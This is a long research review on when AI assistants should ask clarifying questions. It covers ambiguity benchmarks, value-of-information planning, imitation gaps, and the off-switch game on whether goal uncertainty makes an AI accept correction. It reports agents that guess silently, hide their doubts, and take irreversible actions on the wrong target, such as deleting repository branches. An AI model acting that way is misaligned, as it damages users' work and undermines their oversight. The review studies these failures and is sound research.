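Su and Cardie tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer instead, no model requested clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages improved the answers but made requests for clarification even rarer.

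The researchers conclude that models detect more ambiguity than their answers show. But many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, and some got fewer than 40% of the clear ones right. A model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't tell them from clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognised about 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones. The models may also have left some ambiguities unmentioned because they were instructed to answer.

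### Asking about the right things

In a reference game, a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener has to pick it out, so it is easy to check whether a description fits more than one object. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, gave models three grids of coloured squares and a description written by a person. They first had each model choose a grid, then repeated the test with an instruction to ask when uncertain.

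GPT-5-mini asked questions on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones, or 13% overall. In the first test, it had chosen correctly on 71% of the items it later asked about, compared with 91% of all items, so its questions covered roughly two fifths of its earlier errors. Qwen2.5-VL 72B seemed unable to identify what information it needed. It asked questions on 24% of items, but about as often on easy ones as on hard ones, and only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. When a researcher answered its questions, its accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%.

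*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a harder game. A person sees a pattern of four blocks and tells a model which of 24 pieces to place, but can't see the pieces. The researchers replayed turns from recorded games with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model for the probability that each piece was the one the person meant.

The models became less certain when instructions were vague, as they should. From the most detailed instructions to the vaguest, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated belief rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats, which is the entropy of an even split over 16 pieces. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the entropy rose only about a fifth as much per step as it did with vagueness. A model often moved most of its belief to the wrong piece instead of dividing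 it among the similar ones. An assistant with this weakness might notice that "clean up" is vague but miss that "the March backup" could refer to either of two folders.

With images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. All three acted on their uncertainty to some extent, as they were more likely to hold off placing a piece, usually to ask something, when their stated belief had higher entropy. But entropy was a poor predictor of which placements were wrong, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Expressing doubt whenever entropy was above the median would have flagged 57–68% of wrong placements and 41–48% of correct ones.

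Poelitz and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1 as severely overconfident because it gave the pieces it placed an average probability of 0.97 but was right 53% of the time. That probability comes from the model's choice of action, and an ideal assistant that has to place something would always place the most likely piece, even if it thought the piece only 55% likely. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 separately for its belief, it gave the same pieces an average probability of 0.55, close to its accuracy. The stated beliefs were better calibrated, but they identified mistakes only about as well as the action probabilities did (AUROC 0.65 and 0.64, respectively).

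The same problem affects Ali and colleagues' measure of confidence, which is how often a model makes the same choice in five attempts. A model can make the same guess every time and still detect that it is guessing. GPT-5-mini scored 96% on this measure for the items it asked about.

A silent guess also makes it harder for the user to help. Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people judge recorded moves. When people saw only the model's usual message, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and 79% of the correct ones. When the message also described the piece the model had placed, they accepted 57% of the wrong moves and still 79% of the correct ones. Adding expressions of doubt based on the model's own entropy reduced these figures to 50% and 60%, so it mostly made people reject correct moves. Describing the action seems to help even when the model can't identify which of its choices are doubtful.

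### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A shopping agent may be unsure because a hundred shirts fit the request, or because the customer never mentioned a colour. A single confidence score can't distinguish these cases, so Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give two scores. The first is the agent's confidence in its next action. The second is its estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much the request leaves unspecified, and the agent must ask for clarification when this reaches 0.5.

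Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, and removed details from half of the requests. Every prompt told the agent to ask for clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The table shows how often each model did so when the request was incomplete.

| Model | Shopping, one score | Shopping, two scores | Household, one score | Household, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
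| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 10.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30.0% | 82.9% | 4.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6.0% | 51.1% | 30.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.9% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 72.9% |

The second score made every model ask about more of the incomplete requests, but it didn't always make the models better at choosing which requests to ask about. Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked at random would choose an incomplete one about half the time. With two scores, 94% of the requests GPT-5.1 asked about on household tasks were incomplete, but only 27% were on shopping tasks, which is worse than random. Perhaps detailed requests were harder to match to a product, and the agent asked when it got stuck. The extra scoring also slightly lowered the average success rate over all the tasks, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

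The user is often the wrong source for missing information, and asking them for facts the agent could look up wastes their time. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 events from simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of them, the relevant information was about the world, such as the airline's rules, and not about what the customer wanted.

Their method of choosing between asking, looking things up and acting raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 17.4% to 28.2%. A version that prompted a language model to make this choice, without calculating entropies, reached 25.8%. The two versions differed by about four shop tasks out of 115 and less than one airline task out of 50, so most of the gain came from having the options rather than from the calculation.

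### When agents guess silently

A model can ask few questions without being overconfident. If 95 in 100 people who say "clean up" want their files archived, or if the user can undo a mistake in a minute, the assistant may do better to go ahead without asking. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, classifies ambiguity as benign when the agent can infer what is missing. Asking more questions can also make results worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), an experiment on AmbigQA questions found that the strategy that asked the most led to far fewer wrong assumptions, but its accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 63.5% without a special strategy. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance often levels off or declines as the number of questions grows.

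A test can therefore show that guessing is a mistake only if the readings are close in probability or a wrong guess does real damage. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a table of data and asked for a model that predicts "value", a word that could refer to either of two columns. The researchers made the readings close by constructing the second column to look like an equally reasonable target. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39–63% of the tasks.

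Guessing between two equally likely columns would produce an error rate of about half, and these agents had nobody to ask. The more serious failure is that none of them mentioned the ambiguity, although adding a note would have taken little effort. In a separate test, Stoisser and colleagues let the agents ask one question. The answers recovered much of the lost performance, but no combination of model and prompt got agents to ask about the ambiguous tasks and not the clear ones. Prompts that encouraged questions led agents to ask about clear tasks, and prompts that were more cautious about asking led them to guess on ambiguous ones. This suggests that the agents were bad at judging which tasks were ambiguous, not just reluctant to raise the ambiguity.

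In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on jobs where errors could do more harm, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. They varied how clearly the instructions identified the target and ran the agents with confirmations switched off. Across five combinations of model and software, agents acted on the wrong object or did more than the job required in 27–46% of all runs, and in 56–68% of the runs in which they acted.

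When the instructions named a unique target, agents that acted chose a wrong one 9.6% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this rose to 75.1%. The agents noticed the ambiguity to some extent, since they asked more often as the target became less clear. But they hardly responded to the possible damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have spread to a shared system and been impossible to undo. An assistant in an assistance game would need much stronger evidence of what the user meant before taking the irreversible action. A user who switches off confirmations may not want interruptions, but that hardly gives the assistant permission to guess when a mistake can't be undone. The experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so stronger models might respond to the stakes more sensibly.

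*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions and in 0% to 33.7% of runs with the other versions, depending on what was unclear.

This drop overstates how much guessing hurts performance. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask usually failed the task. The 0% comes from the version with missing rules, in which the agents had to obey restrictions that their instructions left out.

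Huang and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if each agent that asked had received complete instructions. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 25.0% to 31.6% when it was ambiguous. The gain may be smaller for ambiguous goals because agents ask less readily when they have instructions that could fit several goals than when they have no goal at all. Even 36.6% is less than half the success rate with complete instructions, largely because most of the agents never asked.

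### Whether post-training causes the guessing

Su and Cardie suggest that models hide their doubts because raters reward replies that seem helpful. Ji and colleagues similarly think rewards for completing tasks favour agents that act. Laidlaw and colleagues' argument about raters who judge a question before it is answered implies the same result. These explanations are plausible, but neither Su and Cardie nor Ji and colleagues tested theirs.

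Some evidence about confidence supports a more limited version of the claim. Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument that RLHF penalises expressions of uncertainty, and a finding that the confidence stated by RLHF-trained models can be more accurate than their token probabilities. If both are right, a model may still be able to estimate its uncertainty fairly well after post-training but stop expressing it in ordinary answers.

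Changing the training reward can make models ask more clarifying questions. CollabLLM did this with a long-run reward, and Matsnev cites another project in which reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on a clarification test from 36.5% to 65.2%. But neither result shows that ordinary post-training removed an earlier habit of asking. A model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably behave as an assistant, so it has no stable rate of asking questions that post-training could have lowered. The people giving help in its training text may also have guessed more often than they asked, in which case post-training only failed to correct a habit of guessing.

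How often a model asks questions also depends on the software it runs in. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding tool and in 10.5% inside another tool, OpenCode. They suspect that OpenAI's tool gives the model an easier way to ask. Huang and colleagues ran their five models in four such tools. When instructions were unclear, agents asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the tools and in 26.6% in the fourth. The choice of tool affected the question rate more than the choice of model.

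Developers could therefore make a model less likely to guess what a user means, without retraining it, by giving it an easy way to ask. But if agents judge ambiguity as poorly as Stoisser and colleagues found, many of the extra questions will be about requests that were already clear.

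## Conditioning on a conversation and planning to learn the user's goal

Having an easy way to ask the user questions helps only if the assistant can tell when a question is worth the user's time. The assistant can infer from the conversation so far what the user probably wants. To decide whether to ask, it also has to consider what the user might answer, what it would do next, and how much better that would be than acting now.

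### One belief, four scores

Take the request to clean up the project folder again, with a belief of 0.8 that the user wants the old files deleted and 0.2 that they want them archived. Suppose the outcomes have these values for the user:

| | User wants deletion | User wants an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant deletes | 10 | −40 |
| Assistant archives | 4 | 10 |

Deleting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 on average, and archiving is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. A question costs the user 1, and the user answers truthfully. Four assistants with the same belief could get four different scores:

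| What the assistant does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Acts on the likeliest reading (deletes) | 0 |
| Samples a reading and acts on it | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04 |
| Takes the best action under its belief (archives) | 5.2 |
| Asks, then does what the user says | 10 − 1 = 9 |

A language model that always gives its most probable reply may behave like the first assistant, and one that samples its replies may behave like the second. A linear probe could recover the same value, 0.8, from all four.

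The right choice can also change while the belief stays the same. Suppose the user is busy, so asking a question lowers the value of the outcome by 3. Asking is then worth 7, which is still more than the 5.2 for archiving. Now suppose the user can also restore deleted files, so a wrong deletion is worth −2 instead of −40. Deleting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so the assistant should delete without asking.

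### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists worked out how to make this comparison in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let U(θ, a) be the value of action a to a user with goal θ, and let b be the assistant's belief. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q can get various answers y, each with probability p(y | q, b), and each would change the belief to some b_y. The value of information is the average value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now:

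VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant should ask the question when the value of information exceeds the utility lost by asking. For "delete or archive?", the value of information is 10 − 5.2 = 4.8 when deletion is permanent and 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 when the user can restore the files.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that an assistant gains nothing on average from asking a question if it would take the same action after every answer. A model that understands the user's answers but doesn't act on them therefore has no reason to ask.

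Many systems choose questions by expected information gain instead, which is the average fall in the entropy H of the belief:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y | q, b) H(b_y)

The expected information gain from the folder question is 0.72 bits, whether or not the user can restore the files. An assistant that asks whenever the expected gain exceeds some threshold would therefore make the same choice in both cases, and with a penalty of 3 for asking, that choice would be wrong in one of them.

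A question can be less valuable when it yields more information. If the assistant's probability that the user wants deletion were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the question would yield a full bit, more than it does at 0.8. But archiving would then be worth 7, so the value of information would be only 3, compared with 4.8 at 0.8. If asking reduces the payoff by 4, the assistant should ask at 0.8 and archive without asking at 0.5. The question is worth more at 0.8 because the assistant would give up more by archiving, and deleting without asking is still too risky.

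Some questions yield a lot of information but have no value. Suppose the user has one of four equally likely reasons for tidying up, and the reason doesn't affect what should happen to the files. Asking for the reason would yield 2 bits, nearly three times as much as asking "delete or archive?", but wouldn't improve the result.

Unreliable answers also affect the two measures differently. If the user misreads "delete or archive?" one time in ten, the expected information gain falls by half, to 0.36 bits, but the value of information falls by only about a third, from 4.8 to 3.3.

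Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also explain that the value of information becomes the expected information gain when the value of the action is replaced with the logarithm of the probability that the assistant gives to the true goal. So information gain is the right measure for an assistant whose only job is to know what the user wants. In a guessing game where every wrong guess carries the same penalty, the two measures will often lead the assistant to ask similar questions.

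The calculation depends on accurate estimates. Dong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the beliefs and simulate the answers in a version of Twenty Questions, in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and the right medical diagnosis earned 10. They compared the value-of-information rule with the best of several simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions, after tuning the simpler rules for each per-question penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the value-of-information rule scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An assistant that uses this rule with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

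### Simulating the user's answer

REVOIR, the clarification system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, uses a language model for every estimate and ordinary arithmetic for the decision. When it answers trivia questions, each turn goes as follows:

1. The model proposes five readings of the request and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR divides each score by the total to get a weight. These weighted guesses, which statisticians call particles, serve as its belief.
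2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each reading in mind. The weighted average, minus any cost, is the value of acting.
3. The model proposes five questions. For each question and each reading, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if asking is worth more than acting. Otherwise, it gives its answer.

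Step 1 is a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. If one reading scores 10 and the other four score 2 each, the first gets a weight of only 10/18, or 0.56. REVOIR may therefore assign too much uncertainty to a fairly clear request and overestimate the value of asking a question.

The researchers tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. In one setup, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, while in the other the user could reject the answer and explain what was wrong with it.

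Corrections matter because they let the assistant learn the user's goal by acting, as it could by asking. Suppose the assistant deletes files the user wanted archived, the user says so, and the assistant restores and archives them, which reduces the value to the user by 2. Deleting first is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 9.6, which is better than asking even if a question reduces the value by only 1. REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating the correction for each reading of the request. It sets the probability of a correction to 1 minus the largest weight, which would be 0.2 here.

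The results below are for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, with scores from 0 to 1. ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, with no separate calculation. REVOIR and its information-gain version had the same word limits for messages.

| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.54 | 1.73 + 1.34 | 0.56 |
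| REVOIR with information gain | 5.32 | 0.54 | 5.66 + 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Asks until entropy is low | 3.86 | 0.52 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.54 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The scores are close together, partly because even a model that paraphrased the correct answer scored only 0.62. The methods differed more clearly in how much input they required from the user. When corrections became possible, REVOIR asked half as many questions, while the other methods asked more than before. REVOIR's total of questions and corrections also fell at every word limit except the tightest, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

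The difference in answer quality was bigger with larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4 mini, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct in both versions of the test. The researchers also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, ReAct asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether it has understood the question. Nobody had told the model that asking questions carried a penalty, so that can't explain why it asked so few, though it may have assumed that users dislike interruptions.

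The results for two other models are harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions under every method. When the user could correct it, it asked almost none, except when REVOIR used information gain. That could be a sensible response to corrections or a general tendency to ask few questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best with no conversation. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors in several versions of the film, and the scoring didn't penalise the extra length. Covering every reading of a request is a reasonable alternative to asking when the assistant only has to provide information, but not when the readings require incompatible actions, such as deleting and archiving the same files.

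### Two questions instead of ten

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to an assistance game because the assistant acts in a simulated house. It might have to make an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk and likes drinks served first, but hasn't said so. The score is the share of the user's hidden preferences that the result satisfies. All the assistants below used Llama 3.1 70B, and all scores except REVOIR's come from the original ADAPT paper.

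| Assistant | Preferences met, familiar users | Preferences met, new users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, whole lists | 35.0% | 33.0% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
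| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO fine-tunes a model by comparing it with a teacher that has access to the user's preferences, and training it to ask questions whose answers would have led it to act like the teacher. REVOIR met 56–59% of preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' tastes, compared with about 44% for Reflection-DPO, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It did so even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask along the way.

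The last three rows for REVOIR show that the decision rule wasn't enough by itself. The whole-list version, which kept six complete guesses at what the user wanted, did no better than ReAct. Ten yes-or-no preferences allow 1,024 combinations, so six lists are unlikely to include the right one. Giving each preference its own probability raised the score by about 16 points under the same decision rule. Examples of other users also helped, raising the whole-list version's score to about 50%.

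REVOIR also stopped asking questions surprisingly early. It asked about two, although the penalty for a question was so small that an improvement of 0.05 percentage points would have justified another. Its performance was well short of what an assistant that knew the preferences could achieve. Either its estimate of the preferences was overconfident or it undervalued further questions. Always asking would not have solved the problem, since an assistant that did so asked 22 questions and satisfied fewer preferences than REVOIR.

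In both tests, a language model played the user. For the trivia questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people judge whether the final answers in recorded conversations would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases but were more lenient, accepting 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users might therefore give fewer corrections than REVOIR received in the test.

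### Better questions without better play

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) studied asking good questions separately from using the answers. In their version of the board game Battleship, a Captain must sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 grid. The Captain can fire up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a Spotter who sees the whole board. The researchers recorded 126 games between people, then had three language models play the Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

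They added three calculations to the models, all using a large sample of boards that fit what the Captain had seen and heard so far:

- For questions, the model proposes up to ten, and a program picks the one with the highest expected information gain. A question is best when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Because the program assumes that the Spotter errs 10% of the time, even such a question yields only 0.53 bits.
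- For shots, the program picks the tile most likely to contain a ship.
- To decide between the two, the program compares the best chance of a hit now with the expected chance after the question, multiplied by 0.95 because a later hit counts for slightly less.

The first calculation made the questions much more informative and almost eliminated those that could not have told the Captain anything new, which had been 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. But the two models' scores rose by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with the share of ship tiles hit. With all three calculations, Llama 4 Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. Both then beat the human players in about 82% of matched games.

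So the two weaker models needed more help using what they learned than asking for it. They also asked at the wrong times. Without help, Llama 4 Scout tended to use all 15 questions at the start, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight questions and saved some for later.

GPT-5 is the best evidence here that a language model can plan to learn without a separate calculation. It scored 0.72 on its own and didn't benefit significantly from the first two calculations. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something equivalent internally. They didn't test the third calculation on GPT-5 because of the expense. But GPT-5 lost about two thirds of its matched games to the weaker models when they used all three. The game is also easier than assistance in one respect, because the Captain knows from the rules what it has to find out and how many questions are left, while a user who asks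 for a clean folder doesn't specify either.

### Planning several questions ahead

REVOIR and the Battleship program look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful in combination. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* makes the same point about questions that mainly serve to make a later question useful.

Suppose deleting the files is worth 10 if the user has a backup and no longer needs them, and −40 otherwise, while archiving is always worth 5. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If the assistant asks only about the backup and hears "yes", deleting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so it archives, as it would have done without asking. Neither question has value alone. But an assistant that asks the second question after a "yes" to the first will find in a quarter of cases that it can safely delete,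 which gains 5 over archiving, or 1.25 on average. If each question reduces the payoff by 0.5, this plan reduces it by only 0.75 on average, because half of users say "no" to the first question. A planner that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain because it would never ask the first question.

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CUP, a system that plans whole conversations. A simulated user wants one of 300 films or products, and the system has at most five turns to find it. A language model suggests what to ask, and a tree search like the one in AssistanceZero simulates the answers by looking up each candidate's attributes. The search prioritizes questions by expected information gain. It also gains points for finding the right item and loses points for each turn and each wrong suggestion.

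The table gives the share of conversations in which the system found the item, all with the small model Qwen3 4B.

| Method | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 37.0% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 32.7% |
| CUP choosing actions at random | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| CUP with information gain, one step | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| CUP with search, no information gain | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
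| Full CUP | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Even with random actions, CUP did much better than the language model alone, so part of the improvement comes from tracking which candidates the answers have ruled out. The full system scored 13 to 18 points higher than the one-step version. Ling and colleagues attribute this gain to planning ahead, which probably explains much of it. But the one-step version considers only information, while the full system's search also penalizes turns and mistakes, so the comparison changes two things at once. A one-step planner that used the value of information might have closed some of the gap.

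The experiment also suits this kind of program unusually well because the list of items is complete, every item has known attributes, and the three language models tested have at most 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model might keep track of 300 candidates without help.

### Copying a good assistant's questions

This doesn't prove that an assistant has to calculate anything. Good human assistants ask good questions, and a model that predicts their replies well will ask those questions too. If every helper in the training transcripts asks "delete or archive?" at this point, the model will ask it and score 9 without calculating that the answer is worth 4.8.

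The reply is right about helpers who know as much as the model and ask when they should. If only 40% of helpers ask and the rest delete, a model that samples its replies averages 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.6, less than it would get by always archiving. Current models don't seem to reproduce even ordinary human habits of asking. *When to Ask, When to Answer* cites earlier comparisons in which language models asked for clarification less often than people did and tended to answer one reading of the question instead.

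Imitation fails more seriously when the helper knows things that the model doesn't. Researchers call this an imitation gap, and *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates it with a goal at one end of a corridor. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student starts in the middle and can't see the goal until it is close to an end. The teacher goes left as often as right from the middle, so the student learns to pick a direction at random at each step and wanders until it reaches an end. If each end is ten steps away and the student sees the goal only on arrival, it needs 110 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there would take 20 on average, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it already knows where the goal is.

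The student in effect uses Thompson sampling. *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) proves a similar result for robots that explore unknown surroundings. The assistant in the project folder that samples a reading uses this method and scores 1.04.

The problem arises even when the helper doesn't know everything. Suppose a colleague who knows the user well is 99% sure that they want the files deleted. For the colleague, deleting has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 9.5, compared with 9 for asking, so the colleague is right to delete them. A model that is only 80% sure and copies this decision gets an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0.

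The right moment to ask therefore depends on who is asking, and people may be a poor guide even when they see the same things as the model. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) found that a model's uncertainty in a collaborative dialogue task didn't match when people asked for clarification. They also found that generating questions from the model's own uncertainty significantly improved its success at the task, and concluded that human questions may not be the best training signal for when a model should ask.

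A model that copies a better-informed helper may also treat its own guesses as evidence, an error that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls self-delusion. It could then become too confident to ask the user.

Transcripts from a well-informed helper also don't show how much users mind questions, since the helper never asks any. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) tries to recover exploration from such demonstrations by inferring the expert's goal, but it needs a separate assumption about how heavily to penalize exploring. For a chat assistant, the developer would have to set the penalty for asking a question using something other than these transcripts.

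These difficulties all depend on whom the model imitates, which a developer can choose. A planner such as REVOIR has access only to the conversation, so it could produce the demonstrations, as Qiu and colleagues used a Bayesian assistant's guesses to train a model to update its beliefs. If that worked, the trained model could ask good questions without running the planner's calculation. It would also copy the planner's mistakes, including any tendency to stop asking too early.

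## Whether uncertainty about goals makes language models accept correction

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can ask before it makes a plan, or it can tell the user its plan and let the user stop it. A stop carries less information than an answer, but the reason for allowing it is the same: the user knows something the assistant doesn't. Researchers who work on assistance games hope this reason would lead even a very capable machine to accept correction.

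### Act, wait or switch off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot could take an action that has value U for a person. The person knows U, while the robot only has a belief about it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, which gives the person U;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead (U) or switches the robot off (0);
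- switch itself off (0).

A person who judges correctly allows the action when its value to them, U, is above 0 and stops it when U is below 0. Waiting for their decision keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, so it is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least as much as acting at once, which is worth the average of U, or switching off, which is worth 0. It is more than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below 0. In that case, a robot that cares only about the person's interests has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because the person's decision gives it reliable information and it loses nothing by waiting.

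The proof works only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth half the average of U, and either acting or switching off would always do at least as well. An earlier proposal was to adjust a machine's reward so that it would tolerate the off switch, but at best this made the machine indifferent to the switch.

### What waiting is worth in the project folder

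Take the payoffs from the project folder, where deletion is worth 10 to a user who wants it and −40 to one who wanted an archive. A stop leaves the folder as it was, which is worth 0. Let b be the assistant's belief that the user wants deletion, and let e be the chance that the user decides wrongly, by stopping a deletion they want or approving one they don't. Then:

- deleting at once is worth 10b − 40(1 − b);
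- proposing deletion is worth 10b(1 − e) − 40(1 − b)e.

If the assistant is 80% sure the user wants the deletion, deleting is worth 0 and proposing it is worth 8 − 16e, where e is the user's error rate, so proposing is better as long as the user errs less than 50% of the time. If it is 99% sure, deleting is worth 9.5 and proposing is worth 9.9 − 10.3e, so the limit falls to about 4%. An assistant that is certain does worse by proposing if the user ever stops a deletion they want.

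The assistant could also archive the files, which is worth 5.2 at a belief of 0.8. Proposing deletion is better than archiving only if the user errs less than 17.5% of the time.

Waiting may also take up the user's time. With a user who never errs, waiting gains 8 points over deleting when the assistant is 80% sure the user wants the files deleted, but only 0.4 points when it is 99% sure. If interrupting the user loses half a point, the more confident assistant should delete the files without waiting.

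When the confidence is accurate, this is often the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an assistant that is more confident than its evidence warrants can delete when it should propose. Suppose it puts b at 0.99 when the right figure is 0.8, and the user errs 10% of the time. It calculates an expected value of 9.5 for deleting and 8.9 for proposing, so it deletes. With b at 0.8, the expected values are 0 for deleting and 6.4 for proposing.

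A designer can't solve this by making every assistant extremely uncertain. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. More uncertainty than that gave the robot a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Which mistakes the user makes

The original analysis of fallible people assumed that they err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They represent a fallible person as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value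 if good and if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case.

In the project folder example, whether the assistant has a reason to defer depends on which kind of error the user makes. Suppose the assistant is 99% confident that a deletion is wanted, so deleting at once is worth 9.5. With a cautious user who catches every unwanted deletion but also stops 5% of the wanted ones, proposing the deletion is worth 9.4. With a careless user who never stops a wanted deletion but approves half of the unwanted ones, proposing is worth 9.7. The assistant therefore has a reason to defer only to the careless user. But if its confidence should have been 80%, the cautious user is a much better supervisor, since proposing is worth 7.6 with them and 4 with the careless user.

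Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that real people don't err by choosing what is worst for them. They also point out that the robot in the 2017 version never learns from the person's behaviour. In their version, people make mistakes mainly between options they like about equally. The person first sends the robot some of their own choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. The robot fits a statistical model to these choices to estimate the person's tastes and how uncertain that estimate is. It then acts, defers or does nothing.

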